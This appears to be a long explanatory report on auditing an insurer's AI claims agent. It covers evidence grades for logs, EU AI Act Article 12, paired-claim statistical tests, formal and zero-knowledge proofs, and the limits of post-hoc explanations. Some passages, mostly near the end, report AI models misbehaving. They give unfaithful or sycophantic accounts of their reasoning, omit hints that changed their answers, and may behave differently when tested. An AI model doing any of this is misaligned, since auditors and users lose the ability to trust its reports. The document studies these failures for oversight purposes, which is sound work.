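The evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the lowest-graded record the conclusion depends on. If the insurer's approval log is an ordinary database, the evidence for Rule A is grade 1, even if the agent's log is grade 3. Grade 1 may be enough for an auditor who worries only that the agent makes mistakes, but an auditor who suspects the insurer's management needs at least grade 2. Signatures alone do not raise a log to grade 2, because the insurer could rewrite and re-sign the log if no outsider held the hashes.

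A high grade does not show how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors public web addresses and excluded 82 of 3,413 from its measurements because its tool might have read only part of their content. For 74 of them, the tool had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The company could hash such a reading correctly, sign the hash and have it witnessed, but the hash would cover only the first part of the page.

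They therefore want every important record to declare its scope in three fields:

- whether the observation finished
- which population the record comes from
- what it excludes, with a reason for each kind of exclusion

If a record comes without a declaration of its scope, the auditor may use it only for conclusions about the part observed. For example, the insurer might export its approval log with a tool that stops at 4,000 rows. The export would be genuine, but about 1,000 payments would seem to lack an approval, and a careless auditor would accuse the insurer of as many violations. A declaration that the export was cut short would prevent the mistake.

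### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 is the EU AI Act's rule on logs for high-risk systems and, like the Act's other high-risk requirements, it does not apply yet. Its first paragraph, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page gives it, requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The second paragraph, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, requires logging of events relevant to three purposes:

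- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. *Article 12, EU AI Act* requires those logs to include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last field would help an auditor check whether a person was involved. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which fields the three purposes require.

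Article 12 allows the provider's own system to write the logs. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it also doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident, so a provider could comply with a grade 1 record. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 does not identify which records would settle a particular claim. An agent's log could list the date and amount of every payment, and satisfy the regulator that logging works, but still lack the approval field that Rule A depends on.

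The insurer's agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 12 would not apply to it anyway. To check Rule A, a supervisor would do better to require the four elements of an auditable claim than to copy the article's wording.

### Reconciling 5,000 payments

With the claim fixed, the auditor obtains the list of payments directly from the bank. It contains 5,000 payments above €2,000. For each one, the auditor searches the approval log for an earlier entry with the same claim number, payee and amount.

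| Finding | Payments | Verdict on these payments |
|---|---|---|
| A prior approval matches | 4,988 | Complied |
| No approval in a complete approval log | 9 | Violated Rule A |
| Approval log for that hour lost | 3 | Undecidable |

The nine payments disprove the claim even though 99.76% of payments match, because a single violation is enough. The true number of violations is between 9 and 12, or 0.18% to 0.24% of the payments.

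An employee may approve a payment hours before the agent makes it, so the log must be complete for the whole period in which an approval could have come, not only for the minute of the payment. In this example, all nine payments came before the lost hour began. If one had come an hour afterwards, its approval might have been among the lost entries, and the auditor couldn't have decided that payment either.

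The insurer may point out that the agent's log has the word "approved" beside some of the nine. This is the same situation as the email to the press address. The agent wrote the word, and only approvals in the approval system count under the claim. An employee may have agreed to the payment in a chat window. That could matter when a regulator decides how serious the breach was, but it does not change the verdict on the claim as both sides wrote it.

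Even if the nine had had approvals, the claim would not be supported. The auditor would have 4,997 matches and three payments with no surviving evidence either way, and the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Before leaving the three undecidable, the auditor should look for a backup of the lost log or a copy on another server, which would settle the matter in minutes.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the data that the company said it did not have

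A Florida lawsuit shows how wrong a company can be about its own missing records. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While he looked for his dropped phone, the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

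Her family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the "snapshot", a package of data from the car's computer that shows what Autopilot detected and planned before a crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot. It had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent the data. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no crash data beyond what it had already handed over.

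In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the entire snapshot and found that the car had transmitted it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

Tesla wrongly treated an empty search result as proof that the data did not exist. The search showed only that two identifiers were missing from the places Tesla looked. Tesla's software had written the record that exposed the mistake, but the police had the computer containing it. An auditor should therefore ask who has kept a record as well as who wrote it.

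*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, gives further details of how the data went missing. The car uploaded the snapshot automatically, received confirmation from Tesla and marked its own copy for deletion. According to testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team, someone at the company had probably also deleted the copy in its central database. A technician who examined the parts for the police swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

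The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data on purpose. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company without a trial, or at least to treat the car as defective without further proof. She refused both requests on April 14, 2025. She was not persuaded that Tesla had wilfully withheld information or deliberately tried to destroy evidence, and the plaintiffs now had the data, with three months left before trial. She found a "negligent failure" to locate and produce it, and ordered Tesla to reimburse the fees and costs reasonably related to the snapshot.

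The sanction was mild partly because the plaintiffs had recovered the data themselves. If they hadn't had the car's computer, they would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and the court would probably never have learned that Tesla had it.

At trial, the jury watched a video the plaintiffs' side had made from the snapshot. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla argued that the driver would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, and the plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The record established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that on August 1, 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, and the company had to pay $243 million. Tesla had earlier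 turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

Tesla asked for a new trial and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On November 9, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash.

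## What tests and formal proofs can establish

No log can show whether the agent followed Rule B, so the auditor has to test the agent by changing the disability in a claim and running the claim again. That test answers the question for only one claim. To reach a finding about the agent, the auditor needs many claims and a way to calculate how much a clean result proves.

### How much a clean result proves

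Suppose the agent violates Rule B in a fraction *p* of its refusals, and the auditor tests *n* refusals independently of each other. Each test has a probability of 1 − *p* of coming out clean, so the probability that all of them do is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the agent violates the rule once in 1,000 refusals, 100 tests will show no violations about 90% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that the agent follows the rule. With 3,000 tests, the same agent would produce a clean result just under 5% of the time.

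To get a general bound, set the probability of a clean result at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

An auditor needs about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula behind these figures to surgeons, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

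The 95% confidence means that if an agent's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, an auditor using this method will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent complies also depends on what the auditor knew about it beforehand.

### Testing Rule B with pairs

The auditor runs a copy of the agent that cannot pay anyone. Each test starts with a claim that the agent refuses and whose file shows a disability. The auditor then gives the agent a second version of the file that differs only in the disability.

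For the claimant who filed twelve days late, the second version of the case keeps the late filing but removes the disability. If the agent refuses this version too, the disability made no difference to the outcome. If it pays, the disability probably made the difference, even though the refusal letter gave the late filing as the reason.

If the auditor tests 3,000 pairs and no outcome changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, the tolerance in Rule B. The test supports the claim without an explanation from the agent.

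Every pair must start with a refusal, because Rule B sets its tolerance per refusal. If the auditor instead drew 3,000 claims at random and the agent paid 2,700 of them in both versions, only 300 refusals would remain. Finding no failures among those 300 would rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

Chance can also change an outcome, since many language models give different answers to the same input. The auditor should run some files twice without changing them. If the agent changes its answer on 1 in 500 of these, about six of 3,000 pairs could get different answers by chance, without any discrimination. Repeated runs of both versions would show whether the agent refuses the version with the disability more often.

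### What changes when a failure appears

One changed outcome in 3,000 pairs raises the upper bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%. The test then no longer supports the claim, but it does not contradict it either, because the observed rate is only 1 in 3,000. An agent that violates the rule in exactly 1 in 1,000 refusals would produce three changed outcomes on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Leaving chance variation aside, the insurer and the auditor could therefore agree on this decision rule:

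| Changed outcomes in 3,000 pairs | Verdict on Rule B |
|---|---|
| 0 | Supported |
| 1 to 6 | Undecidable without more tests |
| 7 or more | Contradicted |

This test often fails an agent that complies by a modest margin. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 pairs without a changed outcome. The insurer might prefer a larger test that allows one changed outcome, which takes about 4,750 pairs at the same confidence.

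The auditor has to choose the number of pairs before the test begins. If the auditor plans 3,000 pairs, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,750, an agent whose failure rate is at the 1 in 1,000 limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

An auditor will often want to check the results every week and stop early if the agent is plainly discriminating. Statisticians call this "peeking", and ordinary tests with a fixed sample size do not allow it. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets.

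A sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the agent treats two groups differently. In each round she sees one decision about a claimant with a disability and one about a claimant without. Her wealth is then multiplied by

1 + *λ* × (*Y*₀ − *Y*₁)

*Y*₀ is 1 if the agent refused the claimant with the disability and 0 if it paid, and *Y*₁ is defined the same way for the other claimant. She chooses the stake, *λ*, before she sees the decisions. With a stake of 0.5, her wealth rises by 50% when the agent refuses only the claimant with the disability and falls by 50% when it refuses only the other one. If the agent pays both or refuses both, her wealth stays the same.

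If the agent refuses both groups at the same rate, the multiplier averages 1, and the auditor can't expect to make money with any strategy. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, her wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching €20. She can therefore check after every decision, stop when her wealth reaches €20 and conclude that the agent treats the groups differently, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Her wealth would reach €25.63 after eight rounds in which the agent refused only the claimant with the disability, if there were no rounds in which it refused only the other claimant.

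Chugg and colleagues demonstrate the method on credit, census and insurance data. But the method compares groups, and a difference between them would not by itself violate Rule B, because people with disabilities may file different kinds of claims.

The auditor can adapt the bet to pairs by starting with €1 and betting that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each unchanged pair multiplies the wealth by 1.0005 and each changed pair multiplies it by 0.5005. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the same theorem applies. About 6,000 unchanged pairs bring the wealth to €20, and each changed pair means about 1,400 more are needed. Being free to look at the results during the test makes it twice as long. A bolder bet would need only about 3,000 unchanged pairs, but a single changed pair would wipe out nearly all the winnings.

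### What the 3,000 pairs take for granted

The formula assumes independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. An auditor might write 30 claim files and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. The agent would probably treat all versions of a file alike, so the 3,000 pairs would provide little more evidence than 30. Finding no failures in 30 independent pairs rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

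The pairs must also resemble the insurer's real refusals. If all 3,000 concern dental bills, they reveal little about how the agent handles claims for house fires. Files the auditor invented may lack the contradictory letters and bad scans that real claims contain, and the agent may discriminate only when a file is messy.

Proxies, details that indirectly reveal a protected trait, are harder to test for. Suppose the auditor deletes the diagnosis from a file but leaves an invoice for a wheelchair repair. Both versions still reveal the disability, so the agent may refuse both because of it, and the test will show no discrimination. If the auditor replaced the invoice as well, the two versions would claim for different things, and the agent might have a lawful reason to treat them differently. For some claims nobody can build a perfect pair. The auditor should report how many such claims there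 are and exclude them from the test's conclusions.

The result applies only to the system that the auditor tested. If the insurer changes the model or its instructions in August, pairs from July no longer count as evidence about the system's behaviour in September. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses *auditing by betting* to detect when a language model's behaviour has changed. If such a test raised an alarm, the auditor would need to run the pairs again.

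Finally, the agent must behave in the test as it does in use, and some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested.

### Driverless cars and rare harms

An insurer can test 30,000 pairs of claims because each test costs little. Running enough tests is harder for car makers, because fatal crashes are rare and each test is a mile of driving. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability.

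American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Kalra and Paddock's study, reports this distance, which matches the result of dividing 3 by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

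By the end of June 2026, cars operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the required 275 million. Waymo still considers this too little to judge deaths separately. The 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Crashes with serious injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, the reduction was 82%.

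This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate. It comes from the company's own analysis, but the company must report its crashes to the federal safety regulator, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The comparison leaves out motorways and snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the latest version than about the fleet's history.

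Most importantly, the company collected these miles after putting the cars on public roads. A regulator deciding whether to allow the first driverless car would not have had them.

### How a formal proof covers every case

More tests reduce the bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. Rule A allows no unapproved payments, so an auditor who wants assurance about next quarter needs stronger evidence than a test with no failures. A formal proof can provide that evidence for software because the proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those no tester thought of.

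The insurer might place a small program between the agent and the bank. The program releases a payment above €2,000 only if the approval system contains an earlier approval for the same claim, payee and amount. A proof that it always does so has three parts:

- a **specification**, which states precisely what the program must do or never do
- a **model of the environment**, which describes the processor, the operating system and the inputs the program can receive
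- a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification in that environment

A separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step of a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it. The auditor therefore has to trust the checker, which is a small program, but not whoever wrote the proof.

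Mathematicians already work this way. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and no human could read it all. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran the proof through the checker and declared full confidence in it. Programmers have written versions of the checker in several languages, so that one version can catch a bug in another.

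AI has also made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The company worked with Theorem, a verification firm.

Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 library entry points could not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A separate checker, Rocq, verified the proofs. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

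### What a proof leaves out

The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to programs that run one task at a time on a RISC-V processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. An insurer that used one of these libraries on another type of processor could not simply rely on its proof. Google DeepMind worked on the Arm version of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that matching the compiled program to its specification took 5.3 million lines of Lean.

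Flaws can also lie outside the verified code. A blogger, kirancodes, had an AI agent attack lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory flaws in the verified code. It did find one in the software that runs Lean programs, and another flaw in lean-zip's unverified archive reader. The proof was sound, but anyone who installed the program would still have installed both flaws.

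A specification can be wrong as well. If the insurer's specification leaves out the line on instalments, the agent can still split a large payment to avoid approval, and the proof will still be valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification firm's blog, argue that now that proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty lies in choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. An auditor should therefore concentrate on these choices and spend little time on the proof itself. For the payment program, the auditor would check that instalments are counted as one payment, that the agent has no other route to the bank, and that the agent cannot write to the approval system.

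### Why Rule B resists proof

The payment program can enforce Rule A whatever the agent does. Even if the agent misreads a policy or invents an approval, the program will not release the money. The proof covers only the software around the model, so it doesn't establish how the model itself will behave.

Rule B concerns that conduct. A specification might require the agent to give the same answer to any two files that differ only in the claimant's disability. Proving this could be practical for a simple model with ten numerical inputs. But a language model reads letters and medical reports in free text, and nobody knows how to define mathematically which pairs of letters differ only in the disability. None of the proofs described above concerns the decisions of a language model.

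The insurer could still prove something useful, such as that its software removes the disability field from each file before the agent sees it. But the wheelchair invoice would remain in the file, and the auditor would need the pairs to find out whether the agent used the invoice.

### Checking a confidential model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. Such an insurer may refuse to hand over its model because it considers it a trade secret.

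The insurer first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope containing the model. Nobody else can see the model inside, and the insurer cannot later swap it for a different one. The auditor then supplies test cases. The insurer runs them and proves that the committed model produced the results, without disclosing how the model works. After the audit, the insurer can attach a similar proof to each decision, so a claimant can check that the decision came from the audited model.

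For Rule B, this would remove the worry that the insurer had quietly replaced the model after the audit. The other assumptions would remain, and a model that passes the auditor's test cases may still behave differently on new ones.

Researchers have made the most progress on proving that a model produced a given output. Proving how a company trained a model is much harder because training is long, often random and far more complex, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). One system in the survey, ZkAudit, has the company commit to its training data and its model, and prove that the data produced the model. Auditors can then request calculations on either. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists searches for copyrighted material among ZkAudit's uses. It gives an image classifier and a recommendation model as examples of what ZkAudit can handle, both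 far simpler than an agent that reads claim files.

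## How post-hoc explanations are made and how to test them

A cryptographic proof can tie a refusal to a particular model, but it doesn't show why the model refused. The insurer will usually offer a post-hoc explanation for that, such as a chart of the factors that counted most, a sentence telling the claimant what would have changed the outcome, or the agent's own account. These come from different procedures and answer different questions.

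### Explaining a model from the outside

Suppose the agent uses a small scoring model, which takes a few facts about a claim and returns a refusal score between 0 and 1. The agent refuses any claim that scores above 0.5. Software can explain a score by running the model on altered versions of the claim, without examining the model's internals.

#### LIME: a simple model near one case

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. For the claim filed twelve days late, the software makes perhaps 100 copies with slightly different dates and amounts and runs the scoring model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, usually giving the most weight to the copies most similar to the original claim, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. A coefficient of 0.04 for days late means that, near this claim, each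 extra day adds about 0.04 to the score.

The result depends on what counts as near. Suppose the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 once a claim is more than ten days late. If the copies range from 11 to 13 days late, they all get the same score and LIME gives lateness no weight. If they range from 0 to 24 days, lateness gets a large weight. Both formulas describe the model properly over their own range, but only the one fitted to the wider range reveals the deadline.

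#### SHAP: dividing the score among the facts

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the facts in the claim, and the winnings are the difference between the claim's score and a baseline score. The share of fact *j* is

*φ*ⱼ = (1 / *m*!) × Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over all *m*! orders of adding the *m* facts to the baseline. In each order, *S* is the set of facts added before *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when those facts come from the claim and the rest from the baseline.

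Take two facts, late filing and disability, with a punctual claimant without a disability as the baseline:

| Filed late | Disability | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Paid |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | Paid |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | Paid |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | Refused |

If the late filing comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and the disability then raises it from 0.30 to 0.90. If the disability comes first, it adds nothing, and the late filing then adds 0.80. Averaging over the two orders gives

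late filing: (0.20 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.50

disability: (0.60 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.30

The shares add up to 0.80, the full difference between the refused claim and the baseline.

The insurer could truthfully report that the late filing counted most. But a late claimant without a disability scores 0.30 and gets paid, so this refusal broke Rule B. The SHAP calculation was correct, but it averaged over two comparisons, and Rule B depends on only one of them, the drop from 0.90 to 0.30 when the disability is removed.

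With ten facts there are already 3,628,800 orders, so in practice the software estimates the shares from a sample.

#### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, such as "If you had filed on time, we would have paid." Claimants can act on this, but they can seldom act on a list of percentages.

More than one such statement can be true of the same decision. In the table, either filing on time or not having a disability would have turned the refusal into a payment. A letter that mentions only the filing date is accurate but omits the fact that matters for Rule B. For a model with few inputs, an auditor can ask for every single change that reverses the decision.

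### A language model's two accounts of itself

The agent is a language model that generates its chain of thought before its answer and uses that text as input for the answer, so the text can influence the decision to refuse a claim. If someone asks "Why did you refuse this claim?" a week later, the reply is new text that cannot have caused the refusal.

The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers these self-explanations unlikely to come from genuine introspection. A model may also produce a coherent but wrong rationale because models tend to give answers that please the person asking. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate. An agent may therefore decide differently when it has to justify each decision as it goes, so the auditor should test the agent in the same mode the insurer uses.

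The auditor may not be able to get the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let outsiders verify, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google shows the full text in its own console but returns only a signed token through its programming interface, while Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. An insurer that rents its model could therefore have only a summary to give the auditor, even if it keeps everything it receives.

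### Six methods, one prediction

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen them give conflicting explanations. The methods might select different top factors, rank the same factors in a different order, or disagree on whether a factor, such as a past bankruptcy, counted for or against a loan applicant.

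Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they divided a picture into regions, but two of the gradient methods produced almost uncorrelated rankings of single pixels.

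Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Their 2022 study covers models much smaller than today's, but they found signs that disagreement grows with a model's complexity. They also point to earlier research showing that explanation methods can be made to mislead.

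### Three tests of faithfulness

Disagreement between two explanations doesn't reveal which of them is faithful. Researchers have three main ways to check a single explanation.

Auditors can test an explanation by removing the factor it names and running the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that does this for odd behaviour in real conversations. For example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B kept misdescribing a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", although it could return numbers above "max". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 runs with these names, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names were very probably the cause. Repeating the test matters because a single run is not definitive evidence about faithfulness, as *From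 Plausible to Actionable* argues.

The removal test can miss a real cause. If either lateness or a missing form is enough for the agent to refuse a claim, and the claim has both defects, removing only one still leads to a refusal.

Auditors can also replace the numbers the model learned in training with random ones, then generate the explanation again. If a chart of important pixels looks much the same afterwards, it cannot have been showing what the model learned. Passing this test proves little, because an explanation can depend on the model and still be wrong about it. The test is also unsuitable for a language model's own account of itself, because a randomised language model writes gibberish.

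The third test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, and guesses how the model will answer the new one. It then guesses again after seeing the explanation, and any improvement comes from the explanation.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

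The output of SHAP is an attribution, a number for each input. Many people read a large number as a sign that changing the input would change the result, and a zero as a sign that it wouldn't. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither reading is safe. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the baseline.
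- It is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Krishna and colleagues compared. LIME falls outside the theorem.

The theorem also requires that the input can take a range of values around the case, and that some of the baseline lies beyond the range the user is asking about. Its second condition is that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and quite differently further away. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. Most attribution methods give the right answer for purely linear models, which don't meet this condition.

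The attribution can mislead about whether a small change in an input would change the score, even in a model whose only input is the number of days a claim is late. For such a model, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score minus the baseline average. Suppose one model gives 0.9 to every claim between 10 and 14 days late and averages 0.4 over the baseline. A claim 12 days late gets an attribution of 0.5, though filing it a day earlier would not have changed the score. In a second model, the score rises steeply over the same days and reaches 0.8 on day 12, equal to that model's baseline average. The attribution is 0, though filing a day earlier would have lowered the score.

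Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any behaviour a user might want to detect. Suppose a test based only on attributions has at least an 80% chance of flagging any model that responds to an input. Some model that ignores the input will get the same attribution as one that responds to it, so the test will also have at least an 80% chance of wrongly flagging the model that ignores it. The test therefore does no better than flagging 80% of models at random.

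This is a worst case, and ordinary training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way an output would move when an input changed, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

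The theorem doesn't strictly apply to an input that can only be yes or no, such as a disability field, because there is no range of values around it. SHAP's ranking was still misleading for the disability field in the table of four scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for some very simple functions when inputs are correlated, and that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed. A method that credited lateness and disability jointly would have pointed to the combination that led to the refusal.

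Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs. They consider a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate, and ask whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, *n* random queries of one input have a 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ chance of detecting this, which is about 92% for five queries. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The auditor's 3,000 pairs of claims follow the same principle, so the auditor can decide whether the outcome changed without using an attribution.

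### Whether the chain of thought mentions what changed the answer

Researchers often test whether a chain of thought is faithful by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. The hint points to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

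Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and did not consistently rise with model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of hints suggesting they had chosen the same answer before.

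These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost double its rate in Chen's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge was more generous, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Two automatic judges could also disagree widely on identical text. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged its hints 68.3% of the time according to one judge and 98.9% according to the other. A company that quotes a single faithfulness rate should also disclose the hints and the judge it used.

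Young also searched for telltale words and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Anyone who keeps only the answers therefore loses most of the evidence. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, which seems too strong, since the prompt asked the models to pick an option, not to list their influences.

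### What models say when someone asks later

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, separately tested the explanation a model gives afterwards. They asked three models for lists on which one item nearly always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred for humans. Others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. Finally, they asked the model why it had left the item out.

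| Model | Item still listed (extreme reason) | Reason disclosed (extreme) | Item still listed (plausible reason) | Reason disclosed (plausible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item appeared on more than 99% of the lists. The chain of thought therefore affected the answer, but the models usually gave some other reason afterwards, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

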